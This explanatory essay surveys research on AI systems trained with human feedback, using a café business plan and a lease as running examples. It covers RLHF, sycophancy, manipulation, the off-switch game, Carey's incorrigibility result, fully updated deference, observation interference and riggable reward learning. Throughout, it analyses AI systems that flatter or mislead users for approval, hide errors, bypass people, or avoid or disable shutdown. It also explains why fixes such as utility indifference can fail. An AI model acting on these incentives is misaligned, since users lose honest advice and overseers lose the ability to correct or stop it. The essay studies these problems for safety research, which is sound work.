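# Whether AI systems trained to learn from people come to exploit them or defer to them

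## How AI systems learn from people, and what an incentive is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from human reactions, such as ratings, corrections and choices between two draft answers. Developers can build a system that treats these reactions as evidence of what a person wants, and judge the system by whether the person gets it. Researchers have argued that this can make it worthwhile for the system to leave decisions to people and accept their corrections. Developers can instead train a system to get good reactions, which researchers have argued can make it worthwhile for the system to flatter people, mislead them or change what they want.

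Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a business plan for a café is any good. The plan is weak because the rent alone would use up the expected revenue. The assistant can point this out or praise the idea. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that nine in ten users would click thumbs-up after praise and six in ten after honest criticism. If the score is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, praise earns 0.9 on average and criticism 0.6, regardless of what later happens to the café.

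If we instead score the assistant on whether the user gets what they want, presumably a café that stays open, criticism scores higher whatever the user clicks. The user's reaction is still useful information. If the user replies that the café is a retirement hobby and losses don't matter, the assistant had the goal wrong, and a different answer will serve the user better. If the user is merely annoyed, the assistant can learn something about tone but very little about the café's rent.

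With *feedback as evidence*, the system infers what a person wants from what they say or do, and its score depends on what they want. With *feedback as target*, the score is the feedback itself. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast using assistance games, models in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows at the start. The machine's performance depends on the true goal, so it gains nothing by fooling the person but can gain a lot by asking a question. The paper argues that training a system to produce highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers.

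An agent that treats feedback as evidence can still exploit it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a formal agent that uses its reward signal to infer the true utility function, which gives each outcome its real worth. They showed that, without a further constraint, this agent picks the same actions as one that simply maximises reward. It takes a reward of 1 as proof that the situation is worth 1, so rigging the sensor to read 1 looks as good as doing the job. They proposed allowing only actions for which the reward the agent expects to see matches the reward it would expect given its beliefs about the true utility. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to see a 1, while its beliefs about true utility give no such certainty.

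The café case is analogous. An assistant that takes every thumbs-up as proof that the user got what they wanted will praise as readily as one that aims for thumbs-ups. Treating feedback as evidence makes a difference only if the system also has a model of how that evidence can be wrong. Even then, a system that learns its goal from people might do well by changing the people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this harder problem with a drug that makes people care about nothing except the drug.

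### Rewards, policies and RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, based on what it observes. At first the policy is more or less random, and training gradually makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

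Nobody can write down a reward rule like that for a good answer about a café. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the rule with a person, who compares short stretches of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. OpenAI later applied the idea to language models, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a version that many developers copied. They hired 40 contractors and went through three steps:

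1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer and expresses the prediction as a single number.
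3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. No human labels entered at this point.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In terms of the thermostat example, the prompt is the observation, the whole answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Lambert notes that one prompt and one answer are usually a complete episode. The reward therefore comes as soon as the answer is finished, so it can't reflect the café's bankruptcy a year later.

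The reward model learns to predict which answer people would rate higher, and reinforcement learning then uses that predicted rating as the score. So although training the reward model looks like inference from evidence, RLHF indirectly treats human feedback as a target.

The reward model is also a stand-in for human judgement, and it makes errors. A model trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit those errors, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding a penalty. The penalty grows as the probabilities the model gives its answers move away from those of a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning. A heavier penalty keeps the trained model closer to the reference model and leaves it less room to increase its reward. The penalty does not change which answers the reward model scores highly, so if raters like praise, a penalised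 model still drifts towards praise, though less than it would without the penalty.

As of 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Flattery can't change a proof checker's result, so the worry about approval applies most directly to the stages where the reward comes from human preferences.

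### Annotators and users

The people who give feedback can be paid annotators or the system's own users. Annotators follow guidelines and usually judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote. In OpenAI's project, most of the prompts came from customers of its programming interface, though the annotators wrote some themselves. Ouyang and colleagues said this feedback captures "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

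User feedback comes from the person who asked, and includes thumbs-up clicks, emoji reactions, the tone of the next message and whether the person comes back the next day. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why developers want it. It is free, so training can continue without expensive manual labelling. It fits developers' commercial interest in satisfied users who keep using the product. It could also help tailor answers to the individual. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, add that expert annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users, which seems right but incomplete.

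Unlike an annotator, the user who asks about the café plan may have money in it and want to hear that it is brilliant. When the user is the rater, the conversation also contains clues about the rater, whereas it contains almost none about an annotator. A system can therefore learn which kinds of people reward which kinds of answers. Williams and colleagues call users *gameable* if a system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. User feedback is a separate problem largely because a system may be able to identify these users from what they write.

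The signals are also odd. Han and colleagues, at Meta, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, which happened for about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. When the researchers gave this reward model the largest weight they tried, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. They also report that optimizing too hard for it produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". These sign-offs do little harm, but they are an easy way to earn hearts and have little to do with better answers.

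*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the system asks an early clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer at the end. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore undervalues questions. This matters for deference because questions are how a system finds out what somebody wants. The team judged such signals unsuitable for direct optimisation and kept them as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Ranking this way still favours whatever users click on, though presumably less strongly.

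### What an incentive is

An objective *incentivises* a behaviour if the policies that score best on it show that behaviour. The idea comes from work such as *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which defines incentives through optimal policies for a given objective in a given environment. One of its examples is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing opinions that affect what people click on. The designers want the system to adapt to the user's interests, but the score can also reward a policy that shifts the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

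Under this definition, a system can have an incentive without intending anything. The incentive comes from the objective combined with the people and setting it applies to. If every would-be café owner gave higher ratings to honest criticism, the same thumbs-up objective would incentivise honest criticism. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system with little power to influence people will probably have no incentive to try, and that scoring a system over a longer period creates more opportunities to influence people.

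Carroll and colleagues use a looser definition, on which an incentive exists whenever a behaviour raises the reward during training. The two definitions can pick out different behaviours. Suppose praise earns more reward than a curt dismissal, and a careful, kind critique earns more than either. On the stricter definition, the objective incentivises the critique. But training proceeds by small improvements and could settle on praise anyway, so the looser definition is useful when examining what trained systems do.

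Training may also fail to find the incentivised behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that this can happen when data is limited, there is too little training, the model has too little capacity, or the policy is stuck where every small change makes things worse. Williams and colleagues started with a model that developers had already trained to be safe, and their training could discover better-rewarded behaviour only by randomly sampling the model's own answers, so an answer the model never produced could not be rewarded. They write that it was "not a given" that the harmful behaviour would emerge, even when every simulated user would have rewarded it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without any incentive from feedback, by imitating novels and internet text.

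### Deferring, exploiting, flattering and manipulating

To *defer* is to leave a decision to a person, or accept their correction, when the system could act alone. The standard formal example is the off-switch game, in which a machine can let a person decide whether to switch it off. Deferring is easy to confuse with agreeing, but an assistant can defer to a user while disagreeing with them. For example, it might explain why the user's café will probably fail, then help with the lease application because the user has heard the objection and still wants to go ahead. An assistant that praises the plan to win a click agrees with the user but leaves them to decide without the one fact they needed.

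An AI system *exploits* a person when it acts against their interests to get good feedback, by taking advantage of their errors, limited view or changeable wishes. Williams and colleagues mention that people like validation and tend to rate an answer before its consequences show, both of which a system can exploit. People also can't see everything a system does, so a user may thank an assistant for booking a flight when the booking failed.

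*Sycophancy* is endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or the user's conduct, when doing so is inaccurate or shows poor judgement. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), the word comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to show". Its historical sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a motive. Most research on language models defines sycophancy by the output instead. One popular definition, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), is giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

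Measuring sycophancy takes care because it can resemble ordinary agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats this answer shows sycophantic agreement, while one that agrees with a user who correctly says 6 does not. Effusive praise for the user is a separate behaviour that can accompany either response. *BASIL* (2025) argues that changing an answer after the user responds isn't always sycophantic either, since the user may have supplied evidence. For example, if the café's landlord has waived the first two years' rent, the model ought to change its verdict on the plan. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tries to account for such differences by labelling each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is before grading the model's response.

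*Manipulation* is influencing a person's beliefs, wishes or actions by means that bypass or mislead their judgement. There is no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues describe four elements on which definitions draw:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing the person raises the system's reward.
- **Intent:** whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this makes no claim about the system's moral status.
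- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the attempt to influence them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off, which requires a view of how they would have fared without it.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. On their account, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it and does not assent has been coerced. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a system can also manipulate with true statements. For example, an assistant can mention three thriving cafés on a street and leave out the eleven that closed there. Harm is the most contested element of manipulation. Software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is meant to change what students believe, and few people would object to that.

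Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF, without constraints on behaviour, likely gives systems an incentive to win labelers' approval by any means possible. This is a claim about the objective, and checking it takes several kinds of evidence. Mathematical models can show which behaviour scores best under given assumptions about what a person knows and how they choose, but they can't show that real people fit those assumptions. Human comparisons, and the reward models that developers fit to them, can show whether raters favour agreement. Training experiments can then test whether systems learn the behaviour. Researchers can run these on simulated users without putting anyone at risk, but they have to decide in advance how the users react.

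Experiments with real people can measure whether they fall for such behaviour and whether it leaves them worse off. Deployed systems show what happens under commercial pressure, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. But companies tend to change many things at once, so it is hard to attribute the result to feedback alone. The most direct test of a claim about incentives is to change the objective, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

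## Mathematical models in which the system defers

The formal case for deference starts from the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined. The same four Berkeley researchers then used it to ask whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Much of the later work, critical or not, changes one of the assumptions in these two papers.

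### The assistance game

Older methods of *inverse reinforcement learning* infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act more or less optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with building an assistant this way. The first is that a machine that copies the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix that by making the person's reward the machine's permanent objective. The harder problem is that watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. The machine would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it asked questions, such as what the steam button does.

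An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine. A parameter θ stands for what the person wants. The person learns θ at the start, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players observe the situation, act, and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, both actions and θ.

In the paper's small example, a person has one turn and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then has one turn and can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

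Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. On her own turn, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But a machine that sees two staples will infer a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best pair of strategies, she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Her teaching and the machine's learning both follow from the shared reward, though neither player has them as a goal.

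Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrations designed to teach with expert demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The machine did better after the teaching demonstrations. It did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was somewhat noisy. It can't learn anything from behaviour it assumes is random, but assuming perfect behaviour also limits what it learns, because many reward functions lead to the same best route and it can't tell them apart.

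These solutions assume that the two players can settle their strategies before the game starts, which the paper acknowledges is infeasible in practice. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much more efficient way to compute solutions, which also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. The person still teaches the machine in the larger games solved this way. The definition also holds θ fixed, so the machine in this model cannot raise its score by changing what the person wants.

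### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. In their game the machine is considering one action, worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The payoffs, which both players share, are:

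| Machine's choice | If the person would switch it off | If the person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the machine's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Theorem 1 of the paper is that, with a rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0. This is because waiting keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. It is the familiar result that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off, where the information is the person's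 choice.

The result depends on the person's choice tracking U. If the switch were operated at random, waiting would let the action go ahead some fraction of the time, which on average can't earn more than the better of acting and switching off. The machine also has no incentive to wait if it is certain of U. If it knows that U is 10, acting earns 10 and waiting earns 10 times the probability that the person says yes. Waiting earns the same as acting if the person is rational, and less if there is any chance that the person mistakenly says no.

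Suppose an assistant can sign a lease for the would-be café owner. With invented numbers, signing is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Signing without asking has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. Asking a rational owner first has an expected value of 7, because she turns down the bad lease.

Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the lease is good or bad. She allows a good lease with probability 1 − e, which adds 7 − 7e, and a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 3e. Asking is then worth 7 − 10e. This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3, so the assistant should ask her if she errs less than 30% of the time.

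Suppose the assistant then learns more and becomes 95% sure that the lease is good. Signing is now worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit on the owner's error rate falls to 5%. An owner who errs one time in ten was well worth asking before but no longer is, even though she is just as reliable. When gains and losses are equal in size, the limit is the machine's probability that the action is bad. Learning what the owner wants lowers that probability for the actions the machine favours, which gives the machine less reason to defer.

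Higher stakes can slow this down. If a bad lease would cost 100 instead of 10, an assistant that is 95% sure the lease is good gets an average of 4.5 from signing and 9.5 − 14.5e from asking, where e is the person's error rate. It should then ask anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

### People who make mistakes

A fixed error rate is a crude model of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive becomes:

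Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The term π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The formula compares the machine's uncertainty, weighted by how well the person's choices track value, with the machine's expected loss if those overrulings were random. The paper's example of a case where deference fails is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

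*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of errors. Its model uses only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case. Waiting for the person's decision is better than acting when the losses the person prevents outweigh the gains the person blocks.

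Unjustified refusals do more than missed dangers to make a confident machine stop asking. Suppose the café owner catches every bad lease but turns down 40% of good ones. At the original odds, she prevents an expected loss of 3 and blocks an expected gain of 2.8, so she is still just worth asking. Once the assistant is 95% sure a lease is good, she prevents an expected loss of only 0.5, and she is worth asking only if she turns down no more than about 5% of good leases. An owner who misses most bad leases but never turns down a good one remains worth asking at any level of confidence short of certainty, as long as asking itself causes no loss.

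Designers might make a machine more uncertain about a person's preference to strengthen its incentive to wait, but too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this tradeoff in a version of the game in which the machine gets a noisy reading of the preference. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty reduced the value of the outcome, and the reduction was sharper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

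It is also debatable whether fading deference is a fault. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game in which a person gives an order each round and the machine decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that the best possible machine always obeys if and only if the person never errs. When the person does err, the best machine sometimes disobeys, and this leaves the person better off on average because the machine can combine evidence from many orders instead of carrying out every mistaken one. In the paper's simulations, obedience falls over time until the machine follows only the orders that are right. People who make more errors eventually gain more, but the gain takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence.

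On this view, the assistant that stops asking the café owner serves her better. But the argument holds only if the assistant has the right model of what she cares about.

### When the machine has the wrong model

Milli and colleagues varied the list of features the machine considered, meaning the properties of an action that might matter to the person. If the list left out features that mattered, the machine obeyed less than it should have, and the person could have been better off with blind obedience. If the list included irrelevant features, the machine obeyed more and still eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. They concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

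They also proposed that the machine obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check whether its model can explain each order taken alone. Their estimation method should almost always support a single order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model lacks something, and the machine then keeps obeying. The check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

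Any such scheme has to assume something about how people err. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2017 that without assumptions about the type of irrationality, a machine can learn nothing about the reward function from behaviour. For example, a person who refuses every lease for a café behaves the same way whether she doesn't want a café and is choosing well, or wants one very much and is choosing wrongly every time.

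*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a wrong model can undermine the off-switch result. In its game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 (if θ is 0) or −50 (if θ is 1). There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

This faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. It can treat a shutdown order as evidence about θ, but no value of θ in its model makes the action bad. It therefore behaves like the certain machine, with a model in which the person occasionally makes mistakes. The fault and the bad value of θ coincide 5% of the time, which causes an average loss of 2.5. Since nobody can earn more than 2 in this game, the person should expect a net loss however they play, and adding a shutdown button doesn't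 help.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- Hard-coding the machine to obey shutdown orders works in the simple game. The person orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the machine ignores this. The result is worth 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the machine works and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine has a way to avoid the situations in which the button works, it takes it.
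- A large reward for shutting down makes even the correctly programmed machine shut down, so nobody gets anything out of it.
- A reward for shutting down that equals what the machine would have expected from carrying on, an idea known as utility indifference, works if avoiding the button costs the machine slightly. It fails if avoiding the button brings a slight gain, for instance because the machine can put the button's hardware to another use.

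Milli and colleagues' initial period of obedience might not catch a fault like this either. Carey imagines a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good one every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad one forever.

The objection doesn't depend on the one in ten chance of a sign error, which is an artificial number. An off switch is meant for when something else has gone wrong, so it is a poor safeguard if it works only when the machine's beliefs and goals are specified correctly. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought it feasible to describe such a machine within the assistance-game framework, though his own fixes did not produce one.

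### Fully updated deference

A machine might also stop deferring because it has learned successfully. According to a page on *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong, designers hope to tell the machine that it should accept shutdown because people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the machine would do even better to learn the goal by observing people, and once it has "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this argument as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to the Berkeley group around Stuart Russell.

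Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of the point in their paper. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. They wrote that if there were other sources, a machine might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

The lease example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the assistant could instead read the owner's old emails and infer from them, with a 1% error rate, whether she would want the lease. Acting on the emails is worth 6.9, while asking an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 6. If the emails suggest that the lease is good, the assistant becomes about 99.6% sure of it, so it should ask her only if she errs less than about once in 230 decisions, which few people manage.

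Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The AI is uncertain about human preferences, as the theory recommends, but this gives it a reason to ask only about the colour, not about the paperclips. Carey's faulty machine has the same defect, since it is uncertain about θ but not about whether the action is good.

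Russell replies that the machine's uncertainty should persist. The off-switch paper, which he co-wrote, gives one reason it might: even a machine that knew someone's wishes exactly could lack some fact about the world, and so choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous. Following Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features would also prolong the uncertainty, because a model with more features takes longer to settle.

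This seems right as a design aim, but persistent uncertainty isn't enough. If the possible gain and loss are equal, a machine that always keeps a 1% doubt will ask only people who err less than 1% of the time. The doubt has to be large compared with human error, or the possible loss has to be large compared with the gain. The doubt also has to concern the choice at hand, unlike the doubt about paperclip colours.

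If a confident machine is right about what its owner wants and has the relevant facts, she loses little when it stops asking her. But it also stops asking when it is confident and wrong, and she may have trouble telling the two cases apart.

### A machine that learns from stated preferences

The original game gives the machine some uncertainty but includes no account of where it came from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added the learning step. They also objected that Wängberg and colleagues represent a person's mistakes as the choices of someone trying to do as badly as possible. In their own version, people have *bounded rationality*, meaning that they choose reliably between very different options and almost at random between similar ones.

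The person first sends the machine a message by choosing between pairs of options, which in the paper's example are risottos with different amounts of butter. The machine uses these choices to estimate the person's tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to serve a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. Asking is always optimal if the person is rational and the machine is uncertain, and never optimal if the person is boundedly rational and the machine has no uncertainty. If the person is boundedly rational and the machine is uncertain, whether asking is optimal depends on how much the person errs and how uncertain the machine is, as in the lease example.

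Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each of whom made 30 noisy comparisons. They compared a machine that kept only a best estimate of the person's tastes with three that also tracked their uncertainty. The machine with only a best estimate never deferred. The other three sometimes did, and differed little in their results, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none. This matters for RLHF because a reward model of the kind described by Ouyang and colleagues outputs one number for each answer. Even if that number is accurate, it doesn't show whether the model is uncertain and should ask.

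The paper counts every decision not to ask as disabling the off switch. This is too broad, because an assistant that books a table without asking first has not prevented anyone from switching it off. The result is more convincing as an account of when a system should ask questions.

Questions also take up people's time. When sending messages carries a penalty, Benavoli and colleagues find that a machine without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person, and an uncertain one defers only if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. At the original odds, asking a rational café owner about the lease is worth 3 more than signing it. Once the assistant is 95% sure, asking is worth only 0.5 more. If a question takes up time worth 1 to her, the assistant should ask at first and later stop, even though she never makes a mistake.

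### When people can't see everything

In the off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth, but users of real assistants often see only a summary of what the system found or did. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied games in which both the person and the machine have a limited view, and asked whether a machine that fully shares the person's goal would ever keep information from the person. They say an action *interferes with observations* if it leaves the person with less information than another action that is otherwise equivalent.

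If the machine knows nothing that the person doesn't, and the person acts as well as possible, the machine never needs to interfere. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote computer where someone has turned off the error log. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without the log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she should do nothing. With the log, she runs it only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this exposes its failures. A system trained on the user's approval can instead do better by hiding the error.

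But Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which a machine with the right goal does best by interfering.

An assistant may have reason to interfere with what a user sees when it has private information and no other way to pass it on. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, and she doesn't. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is hide the versions that won't work. Taken alone, hiding a version removes information. But if she knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than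 by each action alone.

Another arises when the assistant needs to find out what the person prefers. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether they are optimised for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both are optimised for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for her, so it alters the display to make one of them look like a graphics machine, and her choice then reveals which type she prefers. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense because it misleads her judgement, even though the assistant wants exactly what she wants.

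The remaining situation arises from human error and can occur even when neither side has private information. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. After reading the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and picks correctly about 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, she is nearly always right when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86, so the assistant should show her the summary.

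A communication channel removes some of these reasons. If the assistant can send the user free and unlimited messages, it can tell her which versions of CUDA work and no longer has to hide any. The incentive to fake the choice of computers remains, because only she has the missing information. It goes away if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if the two have agreed on a code that lets her signal them through her choices. A channel doesn't help with the manual, since neither side has private information to share. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time and effort and will sometimes be misunderstood, so they expect interference to matter even where an assistant can send text.

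The paper also simulates a shopping game with five products. The person sees one attribute of each product, the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them, and the assistant can hide products. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for the person. With a more rational person, it did best by hiding fewer, because hiding a product also made the person's knowledge of it useless. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made things worse. The simulated people didn't consider why some products were missing, so the game can't show how real shoppers would react.

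These results make it harder to judge an assistant by its behaviour, because one that leaves out information may be exploiting the user or sparing them a confusing manual.

A limited view also weakens the off-switch result, a case that Garber and colleagues (2024) study as the partially observable off-switch game. In the lease example, suppose that only the assistant has read a survey of the building, which is either excellent or middling, and only the owner knows whether she likes the street. All four combinations are equally likely. If she likes the street, the lease is worth 10 with an excellent survey and 2 with a middling one. If she dislikes it, those values are 1 and −6.

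If the assistant always asks, an owner who dislikes the street expects −2.5 on average from signing and sensibly refuses, even when the survey is excellent. Always asking is worth 3 on average, while signing at once when the survey is excellent and asking only when it is middling is worth 3.25. The best assistant therefore bypasses the owner half the time, even though she is perfectly rational. If the assistant can show her the survey and she can understand it, asking her every time is also worth 3.25.

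## Mathematical models in which the system influences the people it learns from

In the off-switch game and other assistance games, the machine can't change what the person wants. A system that keeps learning from people while it works may be able to influence what they tell it, because their answers can depend on whom it asks, how it asks and what it has already told them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a system gains by steering the answers.

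### Choosing whom to ask

The running example is a child who chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. The child chooses which parent to ask, and aims for the highest reward under whichever goal results.

A *learning process*, in this paper, is a rule that turns the complete record of what an agent did and saw into a probability for each possible goal. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not decide it. Formally, each possible world μ must come with fixed probabilities for each reward function R, such that

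P(R | record) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | record),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. This is ordinary updating on evidence. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions make no difference to the average of the reward functions it can expect to end up with, and *riggable* if they do. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The child's rule can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the parents are likely to say:

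- Suppose the parents always agree, and banker and doctor are equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent only reveals the answer they share.
- Suppose each parent independently has an even chance of saying banker. The process is unriggable, because the child ends up in banking half the time whichever parent it asks. It is still influenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
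- Suppose the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor. The process is riggable. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother, and it has chosen its goal rather than learned it.

An agent with a riggable process may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career follows. Asking the father is then better by a banker's standards (10 against 9) and by a doctor's (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because her answer will lead it to adopt a banker's standards and score 9, whereas the father's will lead it to adopt a doctor's and score 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never does this if the process is unriggable.

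But unriggable processes can go wrong too, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The definition concerns only the average over tosses, which stays the same even though the agent has reversed what it learns from each toss.

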